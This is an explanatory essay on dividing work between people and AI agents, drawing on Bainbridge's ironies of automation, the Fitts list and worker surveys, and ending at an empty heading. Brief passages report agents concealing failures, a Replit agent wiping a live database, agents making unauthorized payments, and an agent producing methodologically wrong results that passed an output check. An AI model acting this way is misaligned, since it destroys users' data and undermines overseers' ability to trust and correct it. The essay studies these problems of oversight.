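# The leftover principle and the ironies of automation when AI agents take the easy steps

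## How a task is divided between a person and an AI agent

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide which parts of a job people will do and which parts machines will do. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and many of its standard cases come from aircraft, air traffic control and power plants. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with the questions of whether a system must be fully automated, for safety reasons for example, and whether full automation is achievable. If the answer to either is no, someone has to divide the work.

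The same problem now arises in offices that use AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a task with tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a company's booking system, without a person directing each step. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a definition of automation that covers agents: a device or system that does, in whole or in part, what a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. But whereas an autopilot's designers fix its functions long before the flight, anyone with access to an agent can give it three steps of a job on Monday and five on Tuesday. As a result, workers or their managers often divide the work themselves, without a human-factors specialist.

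A step is a part of a task that someone can assign to a person or to an agent; the human-factors literature calls it a "function" or "subfunction". The choice of where a step begins and ends is partly a matter of taste, since "write the report" can be one step or twenty. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, question an assumption behind lists of steps, which they call the substitution principle: that a machine can replace a person at one point in the work and have only its intended effects. In their view, substitution generally works only where the parts of the work do not interact. The parts of professional work usually do interact. For example, a lawyer who reads the contracts herself learns things that she will use when she advises the client, and a list of steps and their times does not show this.

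The remainder is the set of steps left to the person after automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating whatever one can leaves people with an arbitrary set of difficult duties and removes the practice they need to perform them. She was criticizing one way of determining the remainder, and there are others.

### Three rules for the split

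The comparison principle gives each step to whichever party does it better. Some writers call it the compensatory principle, because each party makes up for the other's weaknesses. Its best-known tool is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. Fitts proposed first analysing the system's essential functions, then asking which ones human operators should perform and which machines should.

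De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list's eleven entries in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day on six of them, including exercising judgment, and storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time. Machines appeared to surpass people on the other five, including performing repetitive, routine tasks, and responding quickly to control signals while applying great force smoothly and precisely. Read literally, the list implies automating the functions that machines perform better and giving the operator the others.

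When Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better in 1951, they warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also recognised that training and maintaining skills might affect how tasks should be divided. The warning was justified, because the entry on storing information is now outdated. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough account of why people automate at all. The principle of comparing people with machines does not depend on the 1951 entries, but someone must repeat the comparison whenever the machines change, which for AI agents means every few months.

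The leftover principle is to automate every step that a machine can do and give people the rest. The name goes back to the human-factors writer Robert Bailey, who called it leftover allocation in 1982. *Requirements for effective function allocation* describes his scheme as one in which the designer automates as many functions as the technology permits and assumes that the human will pick up whatever remains. The designer never has to check whether a person could do the remaining work. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分*, a Japanese text whose title means "function allocation", compares the human share to the scraps of a meal after the machine has eaten the tasty parts.

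Later writers, including Erik Hollnagel, call this rule the leftover principle, and its meaning has changed slightly along with its name. Hirose (2020), in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, describes a rule that pushes people into tasks too complex to automate. An article on software operations in Communications of the ACM describes it as automating the easy parts, partly because engineers learn from the easy cases how to automate the difficult ones. Both versions imply that the leftover tasks are hard, which Bailey's rule does not. A person may keep a trivial step because the law requires a signature or because the agent has no access to a database. Whether the leftover steps really are harder is therefore an empirical question.

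The leftover principle is also ambiguous about money. Allspaw (2013), in *A Mature Role for Automation*, quotes the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who describe designers who automate every subsystem that brings an economic benefit and "leave the operator to manage the rest". This rule is narrower than automating whatever one can. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer William Rouse in treating cost as a separate basis for dividing work, called economic allocation, under which a person keeps a function if a machine could do it only at a higher cost. The two rules will often agree when an agent costs little to run compared with an hour of a professional's time. Here, "leftover principle" means the version based on what a machine can do.

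The comparison principle and the leftover principle often produce the same split. Suppose a team will accept a step if it comes out right at least 90 times in 100. Under the comparison principle the agent gets the step when its score is higher than the person's. Under the leftover principle it gets the step when its score reaches 90, whatever the person's score is. With invented scores, four cases are possible:

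| Agent's score | Person's score | Comparison principle | Leftover principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 95 | Agent | Agent |
| 70 | 97 | Person | Person |
| 93 | 99 | Person | Agent |
| 60 | 50 | Agent | Person |

If every step in a job resembles those in the top two rows, an observer who sees only the finished split cannot tell which principle produced it. But a designer who followed the comparison principle has some evidence that the person is good at the remaining steps, or at least better than the machine, while one who followed the leftover principle has evidence only about the machine. Steps in the bottom row are a problem for both principles because neither the person nor the machine can do them properly. De Winter and Dodou record the complaint that the Fitts list ignores such cases. Under the leftover principle, the person gets these steps by default.

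Complementary allocation divides a task according to how well the person and the machine work together, including what the person needs to stay competent. Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wanted to stop treating human and machine as competitors but keep the facts about what each does best. A designer may therefore give a person a step that the machine does better, if doing it keeps the person informed or in practice. A split can cause skill decay, which is the loss of an ability through lack of use. It can also keep newcomers from skill formation, which is the first acquisition of an ability, usually through practice with feedback.

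The split can also change over time. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner, whose pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If a designer had to assign each function permanently to the pilots or the automation, there would be four possible designs, none of them practical. Designers who apply the comparison or leftover principle have traditionally made this kind of permanent assignment.

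### Driver assistance

A familiar form of driver assistance combines two rules in one product. The car steers and holds its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system reaches its limits. In a takeover, the person resumes work that the machine was doing, usually because the machine failed or stopped.

The comparison principle would give the steering and speed control to the car because a controller responds quickly and applies force smoothly, and would have the driver watch because people have better judgment when something odd happens. On the leftover principle, the driver watches because manufacturers could build a system that steers and holds a speed on an ordinary road but not one that copes with every road. But watching a car that mostly drives itself is also a step, and applying the comparison principle fully would mean asking whether people are any good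 at it. *Requirements for effective function allocation* points out that Fitts's own report suggested the opposite arrangement, with machines monitoring people.

Inagaki mentions a different division, in which the driver steers and the computer controls only the speed. He calls it complementary because the two parts together make up the whole function. It may also be complementary in the wider sense, since a driver who is steering has to keep looking at the road, but that depends on how drivers behave. Hirose studied a higher level of automation, where the car does most of the driving and the human must be ready to take over, and concluded that drivers have to stay involved even then. His evidence is a simulation of time-critical situations, which shows how problems could arise but not how often real drivers would meet them.

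Re-entry time is the time a person taking over a task needs to understand the state of the work before acting on it again. A driver on a motorway has only seconds for this. Office work usually allows more time, which is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions from cars and cockpits to AI agents.

### A software repair in six steps

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice, and an engineer working alone would need 240 minutes to fix it. The figures in this example are invented. In the split below, an agent reproduces the fault on a test machine, writes the fix, and writes and runs the tests.

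| Step | Minutes for the engineer alone | Who does it after the split |
|---|---:|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 30 | Agent |
| Find the cause | 60 | Engineer |
| Choose the remedy | 20 | Engineer |
| Write the change | 60 | Agent |
| Write and run tests | 50 | Agent |
| Decide on release | 20 | Engineer |
| Total | 240 | Agent 140, engineer 100 |

The engineer is left with 100 minutes of work: finding the cause, choosing the remedy and deciding on release. Either of the first two rules could have produced this split. The team may have compared the agent with its engineers on each step and found the agent better at three, or it may have given the agent every step the agent could do acceptably, which came to the same three. The engineer may have kept the release decision regardless of ability, because the company wants a named person to answer for it. Real teams may well let an agent look for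 the cause too. This example keeps the split fixed so that the effects of changing it are easy to see.

Writing the change and testing it form a chain, meaning adjacent steps that an agent completes without a person in between. These two steps account for 110 of the original 240 minutes. The work changes hands three times. It goes to the engineer after the agent reproduces the fault, back to the agent after she chooses a remedy, and to her again for the release decision.

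The figure of 100 minutes is a simple sum. It holds only if she finds the cause just as fast without having reproduced the fault herself, and judges a change she did not write as quickly as one she did. It also leaves out re-entry time. If she needs 10 minutes to catch up each of the two times the work returns to her, her share rises to 120 minutes and the saving falls from 140 to 120. Catching up would have to take 70 minutes each time to cancel the saving, so on time alone the split looks hard to beat. A designer following complementary allocation might still have her reproduce the fault as well, on the theory that watching it happen helps her find the cause. This adds 30 minutes of her time to every repair, so it is justified only if the theory is true.

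The merits of such a split depend on whether those 100 minutes are harder than the 140 that went to the agent, whether engineers acquire and keep the skill for them, and whether the three steps make sense together as a job. People who reject the leftover principle argue that it leaves a person with work nobody would have designed on purpose and erodes the skill that work requires. People who accept it argue that an agent should do every step it can do to an acceptable standard, because the time saved is worth more than the practice lost. A third group would first design the person's part as work that someone can do well and stay good at, and only then decide what to give the agent.

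## The case against leaving people whatever cannot be automated

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep a physical process within its limits. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which reuses her title *Ironies of Automation*, connects her paper with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had helped cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge thought this approach would disappoint, for two reasons. Designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. And a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

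That is why she calls the remainder arbitrary. Each task is left to the operator because engineers could not automate it, and the designer may have given little thought to the support the operator will need. She writes only that this can happen, and tasks left over in this way might still make up a decent job. To show that they usually don't, she needs further premises about the duties that remain in an automated plant, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

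### What an operator needs in order to take over

An operator who takes over a plant needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and awareness of its current state. Operators maintain all three by controlling the process, and automation removes that activity.

Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the output moved smoothly to the target. Inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner. When the output swings, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or an adjustment was misjudged, and correcting the misjudgments is extra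 work.

Operators also retrieve their knowledge of the process more efficiently if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and then forgot about. She adds that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. In 1983 former manual operators were still running many automated plants, and she reported a worry that the next generation would never acquire the skills these plants relied on.

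An operator's picture of the plant's current state consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out. These are more useful than raw readings but take time to build up. In manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately on an automated plant doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

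These losses happen at different speeds. An operator who stops controlling the process soon loses track of its current state, but can catch up with perhaps half an hour of attention. Knowledge and manual skill fade more slowly and take longer than that to recover. This difference matters a good deal in an office, but little in an overheating plant, where the operator may not have half an hour to catch up.

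The last premise is that an operator usually takes over because something is wrong, so the process needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average. If the earlier premises are right, automation has made the operator less skilled and busier.

Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes accidents that closely resemble this. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into an automated navigation system, then raised its limit on turning to silence the alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn more sharply, the mate switched to manual steering and set off growing swings that heeled the ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch reads this as the oscillation that Bainbridge predicted. It seems better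 evidence that operators lack a picture of what the system is doing than that their skills fade, since the mate did not know about the settings that were causing the turns. Accidents chosen because they fit a theory also can't show how often takeovers fail, because successful takeovers don't lead to accident reports.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Bainbridge argues that only having to watch the automatic system, and call a supervisor if it misbehaves, is harder than it seems. The supervisor may be out of practice too. According to the vigilance research she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so an alarm is needed to detect problems. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for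 a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an operator whose attention never flagged could not check a computer's decisions as they happen when those decisions can be fully specified, because the computer makes them faster than a person, considers more variables and applies more exact criteria. Bainbridge calls monitoring such decisions "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate for these decisions, human judgment is also a poor basis for accepting or rejecting them.

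That conclusion is too strong for work where checking is easier than deciding. Someone who could never have repaired the billing program in the earlier example may still be able to run last month's invoices through the repaired version and see whether anyone is billed twice. But this check takes time that Bainbridge's operator does not have.

Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine about 300 miles from San Francisco. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots recovered it. Bainbridge had concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. People's performance declines gradually under strain, which the Fitts list counts as a human advantage, but she thought designers should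 avoid this in machines because it makes a failure harder to spot.

She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators get plenty of experience controlling the process when alarms go off all day, but almost none when alarms are rare. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly argues that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice.

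A more reliable agent can be safer even if it leaves engineers out of practice. Suppose an agent attempts 200 repairs a year. If it fails on one in ten, an engineer takes over 20 times, stays in practice and botches, say, two of the 20. If it fails on one in 200, she takes over once, badly out of practice. Even if she is certain to botch that repair, the company has one botched repair a year instead of two. The less reliable agent causes less harm only if that one botched repair does more than twice as much damage as each of the other two. This could be true of a reactor, and it may be true of some software. But Bainbridge's conclusion was about how much training operators need, and it holds even where the more reliable system causes less harm overall.

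### Hard steps, and steps that become harder

Bainbridge argues that losing the easy steps of a task can make the hard steps harder for a person. In her section on collaboration between people and computers, she writes that automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". People who cite her often confuse this with the weaker claim that the steps left to people include hard ones.

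A manager can accept the weaker claim and still see no reason to change how the work is split. Finding the cause of the double charges was hard before the company had an agent, and if it takes the engineer 60 minutes either way, the agent has made nothing worse. A larger share of her day is now difficult work, which may tire or please her, but the sum in the earlier table is correct. If the stronger claim is true, that sum overstates the time saved. She may now need 90 minutes because she did not watch the fault happen or because she has written so little billing code this year. The split would then have caused the extra 30 minutes, and the manager should subtract them from the time saved.

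The two explanations in that example affect repairs at different times. Not having watched the fault happen affects the first repair after the company adopts the agent. The effect of having written little code appears in repairs in later years, so a week-long trial would miss it.

Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the stronger effect but does not measure it. Her paper is a short review and includes no experiment in which people do the same hard step with and without the easy ones. Some of the research she cites also suggests the opposite. She reports that Ephrath and Young found manual control better for a single control loop but an autopilot better in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen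 and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. Losing the easy steps can therefore help people with the hard ones if the easy steps were competing for their attention. Experiments on takeover are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Automation changes the work that remains

Bainbridge mostly takes the remaining tasks as given and asks whether a person can still do them. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to the earlier step of dividing tasks between people and machines. Their title refers to lists, like the Fitts list, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They hold that asking who does what cannot produce good coordination between people and automation, because automation "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. On this view, a designer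 can't automate three of six steps and expect the other three to stay the same.

Dekker and Woods aimed this criticism at the comparison principle, but it applies equally to the leftover principle. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines*, a trade article about software, treats both principles as forms of the substitution principle that Hollnagel and Dekker question. A writer on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) adds a practical example. People who work together can set their own pace, but when a person works with a computer, the automated part sets the pace and the person has to keep up.

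In the billing repair, splitting the work between the engineer and an agent creates three new tasks for her. She has to describe the remedy precisely enough for the agent to carry it out, read a change she did not write, and decide how far to trust tests written by the same agent that made the change. None of these tasks is among the six original steps, so a designer who applied the leftover principle to those steps would never have considered whether she could do them well.

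Dekker and Woods's conclusion that quantitative allocation does not work seems too strong. A team can time whole repairs, including all the new steps, before and after adopting an agent, and count the faults that reach customers. Their observation is also not clearly a complaint about automation, since people who adapt their skills may become very good at instructing and checking agents, and some of the old skills may no longer matter. Bainbridge's argument rules this out only where people still need the old skills when the machine fails.

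### The argument applied to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's critique to people who use and supervise AI agents. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper relies on other people's research and reports no new data. They argue that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires, and that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes this worse.

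Someone who gives an agent a job wants the result, but is also supposed to approve its actions, check that they are accurate and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other software and drafts faster than anyone can properly review them. Many users respond by approving whatever the agent asks for, a habit known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill to judge it and their awareness of what the agent is doing, which leaves them ill-equipped to catch a serious error when it occurs.

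Their most direct evidence about agents comes from a study of developers by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu. As Mitchell and colleagues report it, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other parts of the argument have quite different support:

| Claim | What Mitchell and colleagues offer for it |
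|---|---|
| Extended use of AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Research on people, including an observational study of endoscopists and brain recordings of essay writers |
| Developers who oversee agents rely on shortcuts | The study of experienced developers |
| People who keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention | Mainly web articles and self-reports, with older research on people supervising unmanned vehicles |
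| Agents can conceal failures from their users | Research on the behavior of agents |
| Careless approvals will train agents to produce plans that are easy to approve | Argument only |
| Overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them | An inference from the other claims |

The claim about training is that a feedback loop could form. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired user approves a confident, simplified plan that an alert user would have questioned. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training may favor more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Each link is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not show that it has happened to any deployed agent.

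The last row states the paper's thesis, but the evidence supports a slightly different claim. Endoscopists who work with AI and students who write essays with it get help with a task or do less of it. If their abilities decline, the likely cause is lack of practice, which is also Bainbridge's explanation. Supervising an agent in the morning need not harm the skills of someone who does the same work by hand in the afternoon. Whether professionals lose skills they seldom use is a question for studies of skill decay, and the answer matters more to this argument than any effect of oversight itself.

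Mitchell and colleagues also state Bainbridge's irony more strongly than she did. In their version, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness degrade. Bainbridge wrote that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Her claim is about how much depends on the operator, and she thought the effect on skill varied with how often the operator had to step in.

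Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects on thinking are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, and that keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out is more demanding than judging a document. They seem right that agents demand more of the user, but this doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Their evidence for that is a few personal accounts and the brain recordings of essay writers, which is weak evidence for a prediction about experienced professionals. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a user needs judgment to make use of an explanation, and that explanations can be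 wrong or increase trust that the agent has not earned.

### Agent work that can wait

A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, but most office work does not. Bainbridge anticipated this difference when she wrote that recommendations for a particular case depend on how fast the process changes, how fast and how often it fails, and how simple and cheap it is to shut down. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, her solution is to shut down automatically. Her hard cases are systems like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilize because it cannot be shut down.

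Stopping a coding agent that works on a separate copy of a program does little harm. If the agent goes wrong, the engineer can stop it, read what it did and delete the copy. The process itself puts her under no time pressure, although her manager may. Bainbridge ends her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, and are less effective under it. Her account therefore implies that the most alarming problem it describes, an unprepared operator who must act in seconds, does not apply to this kind of work.

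The missing picture is also a smaller problem, because the engineer can rebuild it from the files and the agent's log. But re-entry takes time, sometimes a lot of it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. An engineer can inspect a log like this at any time, but she will probably do so only when she already suspects something.

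Vigilance research applies less well to overseeing agents than Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cites is for watching a source on which very little happens, whereas an agent's log contains too much. The closest match in office work is a user who waits for an agent to ask permission and repeatedly clicks "yes". A reviewer who reads a finished piece of work once, at a time of her choosing, has a different job and may do it badly for different reasons.

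The engineer also differs from Bainbridge's operator in how often she does the remaining steps. The operator rarely takes over, and so gets little practice at it. The engineer finds causes and chooses remedies in every repair, so if frequent use maintains a skill, as Bainbridge assumes, she should stay good at both. She may lose the knowledge she gained from the steps she no longer does, such as how the billing code fits together or which faults the tests tend to miss. Whether this loss matters depends on how much she uses that knowledge when she looks for a cause.

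The premise about knowledge still holds despite all these differences, because extra time doesn't supply knowledge that a person lacks. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds of each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. The team later found on review that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

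Nobody in that laboratory had to act quickly. The team examined the results and records after running the agents. They caught the error because they knew how biologists analyze such data and why variation between flies matters. Another person with the same records and unlimited time might have seen only a tidy file of plausible numbers. The case is limited because these researchers were looking for faults in agents, unlike most people who use agents at work. It also shows only that reviewers need such knowledge, not whether they would lose it by delegating the analysis.

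Strauch describes a case in which people had plenty of time and still failed to correct a wrong explanation. In 2010 a pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control center in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours the operators took the alarms for a column separation, a break in the flow inside an intact pipe. They called in supervisors, who agreed with them. Twice they ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, for just under an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons. Strauch connects the supervisors' failure with Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either, though his account does not establish that these supervisors had lost knowledge they once had.

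### Agent work that nobody can reverse

Mitchell and colleagues would dispute how much agent work can wait for review. They argue that nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent could fail, so someone must assess its actions while it runs. This conclusion holds only for actions that take effect at once. If an agent's changes stay in a separate copy until the engineer accepts them, she can assess them the next morning.

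But agents also do things that take effect at once. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files, leak sensitive information, make unauthorized payments, publish private data or exploit weaknesses in other people's software. Their example of deletion is a Replit coding agent that wiped a live database. Many routine office actions are just as final. When an agent emails a customer, submits a bid or files a document with a court, its user can apologize for the action or correct it but not undo it.

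Many of these actions can still be held before they take effect. An email does no harm as a draft, and a payment can sit in a queue until someone approves it. The approver has as much time as the company allows, and the delay usually causes few problems. Approving the action well takes the same knowledge as reviewing any other work, and enough attention to notice that this request is unlike the previous 39. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

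Reversibility also depends on when someone notices the error. If the agent's repair to the billing program is faulty, the engineer can restore the old version within minutes of finding out, but if that takes three months, the company has already charged the wrong amounts three times, and some customers have paid overdraft fees or left. Passi and Singh warn that small early mistakes, such as a wrong assumption about what the user wants, can compound during a run until they are expensive or impossible to reverse. Such a mistake can compound further when an agent works overnight on a chain of 30 steps than when it stops after three.

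The work most like that in Bainbridge's plants cannot be undone and is harmful to delay, as when an agent trades securities, blocks an intruder on a company's network or speaks with a customer on the telephone. Stopping to ask a person may do as much harm as the error would, and a person who takes over in the middle has seconds to understand the situation. Bainbridge argued that when a failure can develop within a few seconds, the designer should provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

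## The case for giving agents every step they can do

An engineer who gives an agent three of the six steps in the billing repair saves up to 140 minutes today, while any loss of skill comes later and may be small. This is the simplest argument for the leftover principle, and for many teams it will be enough. Research on automation, workers' preferences and the economics of jobs also supports the principle.

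### A rough rule that gives an answer

De Winter and Dodou treat the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains how designers have already divided work between people and machines, namely by the comparison principle. They judge it by six criteria for appraising models in the cognitive sciences, including simplicity and fit with observed data, and conclude that it is an adequate approximation. Their test is informal. They assess the fit with data by citing other researchers' descriptions of typical systems, in which computers run the controls while operators diagnose and plan, and do not count how many real designs follow the principle.

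Defenders of a rough rule prefer it partly because the alternatives give designers little to act on. Theories of complementarity list many things a designer should consider, but they are hard to refute and don't determine whether to automate a particular function. Detailed mathematical models do give answers, but only for narrow problems, such as how long an in-car system should wait between messages to the driver. This argument applies well to AI agents. A team leader can find out in an afternoon whether an agent writes acceptable tests, but would need five years to find out what engineers lose by not writing tests for that long.

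De Winter and Dodou also argue that the ironies of automation were known before 1983. In the 1951 report that contains the list, Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They wrote that controllers cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they have understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some manual skill. Evidently, someone can compare people with machines function by function and still see the dangers that Bainbridge later described.

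But Fitts and his colleagues also concluded that people should have active tasks, because activity keeps them alert and informed. A designer who takes this advice is already practising complementary allocation. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

An accurate description of what designers do also doesn't show that they are right to do it. Bainbridge agreed that designers automated whatever they could, and criticized them for it. The remaining defence is the practical point that a team can apply the rule now, using a test it has the resources to run.

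### What workers want to hand over

Agents often take over steps that people would be glad to lose. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from a US Department of Labor database. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 people who research or build AI agents rated how far existing systems could do each task.

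The average worker rating was above 3 ("moderately") on 46.1% of the tasks. Among individual answers of 3 or higher, the most common reason, given in 69% of cases, was that automation would free up time for high-value work.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) looked at why workers want to give up some tasks and not others in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* They had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks on five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as that the task feels pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. Processing loan applications scored high on these statements, and planning fundraising events scored low. For each standard deviation increase in a task's score, workers' wish to have an AI do it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks would need less of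 their involvement, though this was their own guess about what AI can do.

These surveys support giving agents the steps that workers dislike. Under the leftover principle, though, agents get every step they can do, and these two sets of steps only partly overlap. Shao and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.17 between how much workers wanted a task automated and how well the experts thought AI could do it. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. Across all occupations, the average reached 4 for only about 7% of tasks.

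Workers also saw a larger role for themselves than the experts did, choosing a higher level for 47.5% of the tasks on a five-level scale from no human involvement to essential human involvement. Shao and colleagues read this as a preference for more control. But they asked how much collaboration each task would need, so the answers mix what workers wanted with what they thought AI could manage, and some workers may have been protecting their jobs. The workers answered between January and May 2025 and might answer differently after using later agents.

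Another problem is that a person may learn a lot from a tedious step. Ghia and colleagues mention a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' information and vital signs less meaningful. This nurse might be happy to let an agent do the recording, but that would be a mistake if writing down the readings is how the nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. Or the nurse may learn nothing from it, like Bainbridge's log-keeping operators. Neither survey covered what people learn from their tasks, and a worker's boredom with a step is poor evidence of whether they learn from it.

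### More time for the steps that remain

Some economists argue, more ambitiously, that people do their remaining steps better when they have fewer of them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the steps multiply. The name comes from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer and refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When qualities multiply, one very bad step ruins the whole product, and improving one step is worth more if the others are good. The worker has a fixed amount of time and divides it among the steps that no machine does.

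*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, works through an example in which the quality of a step is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it. Suppose a job has two steps, the worker has eight hours, and each hour adds 0.1 to the quality of a step. A worker who does both steps does best by spending four hours on each. If an agent takes the first step, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second.

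| Who does the first step | Quality of first step | Quality of second step | Output (product of the two) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Agent as good as the worker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Agent somewhat worse | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Agent half as good | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Agent a quarter as good | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

If the agent does its step only as well as the worker did, output doubles, because the second step is now done twice as well. Output falls only if the agent is less than half as good as the worker was. The threshold is also one half when an agent takes three of six steps, provided the steps are equally demanding. The leftover principle is therefore easiest to defend when the agent does a step acceptably but less well than the person would. Under the comparison principle, the person would keep that step, which could make the whole job worse.

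Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm cannot evaluate each step separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. They also find that workers' income can rise when only some steps are automated, because the remaining steps become more valuable.

This argument is weakest in assuming that an hour of work still adds 0.1 to the second step after the worker has given up the first. Bainbridge's claim that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder means that this number can fall. The lower the agent's quality, the smaller the fall needed to erase the gain. The number would have to fall by half if the agent's quality is 0.4, but only by one fifth if it is 0.25.

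*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, builds this effect into a theory. Doing one task may raise a worker's productivity at related tasks, which could explain why employers hire people for whole jobs rather than by the task. If so, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some automatable tasks to stay productive at the others. The larger gain comes from automating the rest of the group. On this theory, an engineer who has to find the causes of faults might sensibly keep reproducing the faults herself, even though an agent could do it. The theory does not establish how strong the effect is in any real job, which a manager would need to know.

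In the O-ring model, the worker also spends the freed hours on the remaining steps of the same piece of work. An employer may instead fill those hours with more pieces of work. That can still raise total output, but the remaining steps of each piece get no extra attention.

### A remainder that keeps shrinking

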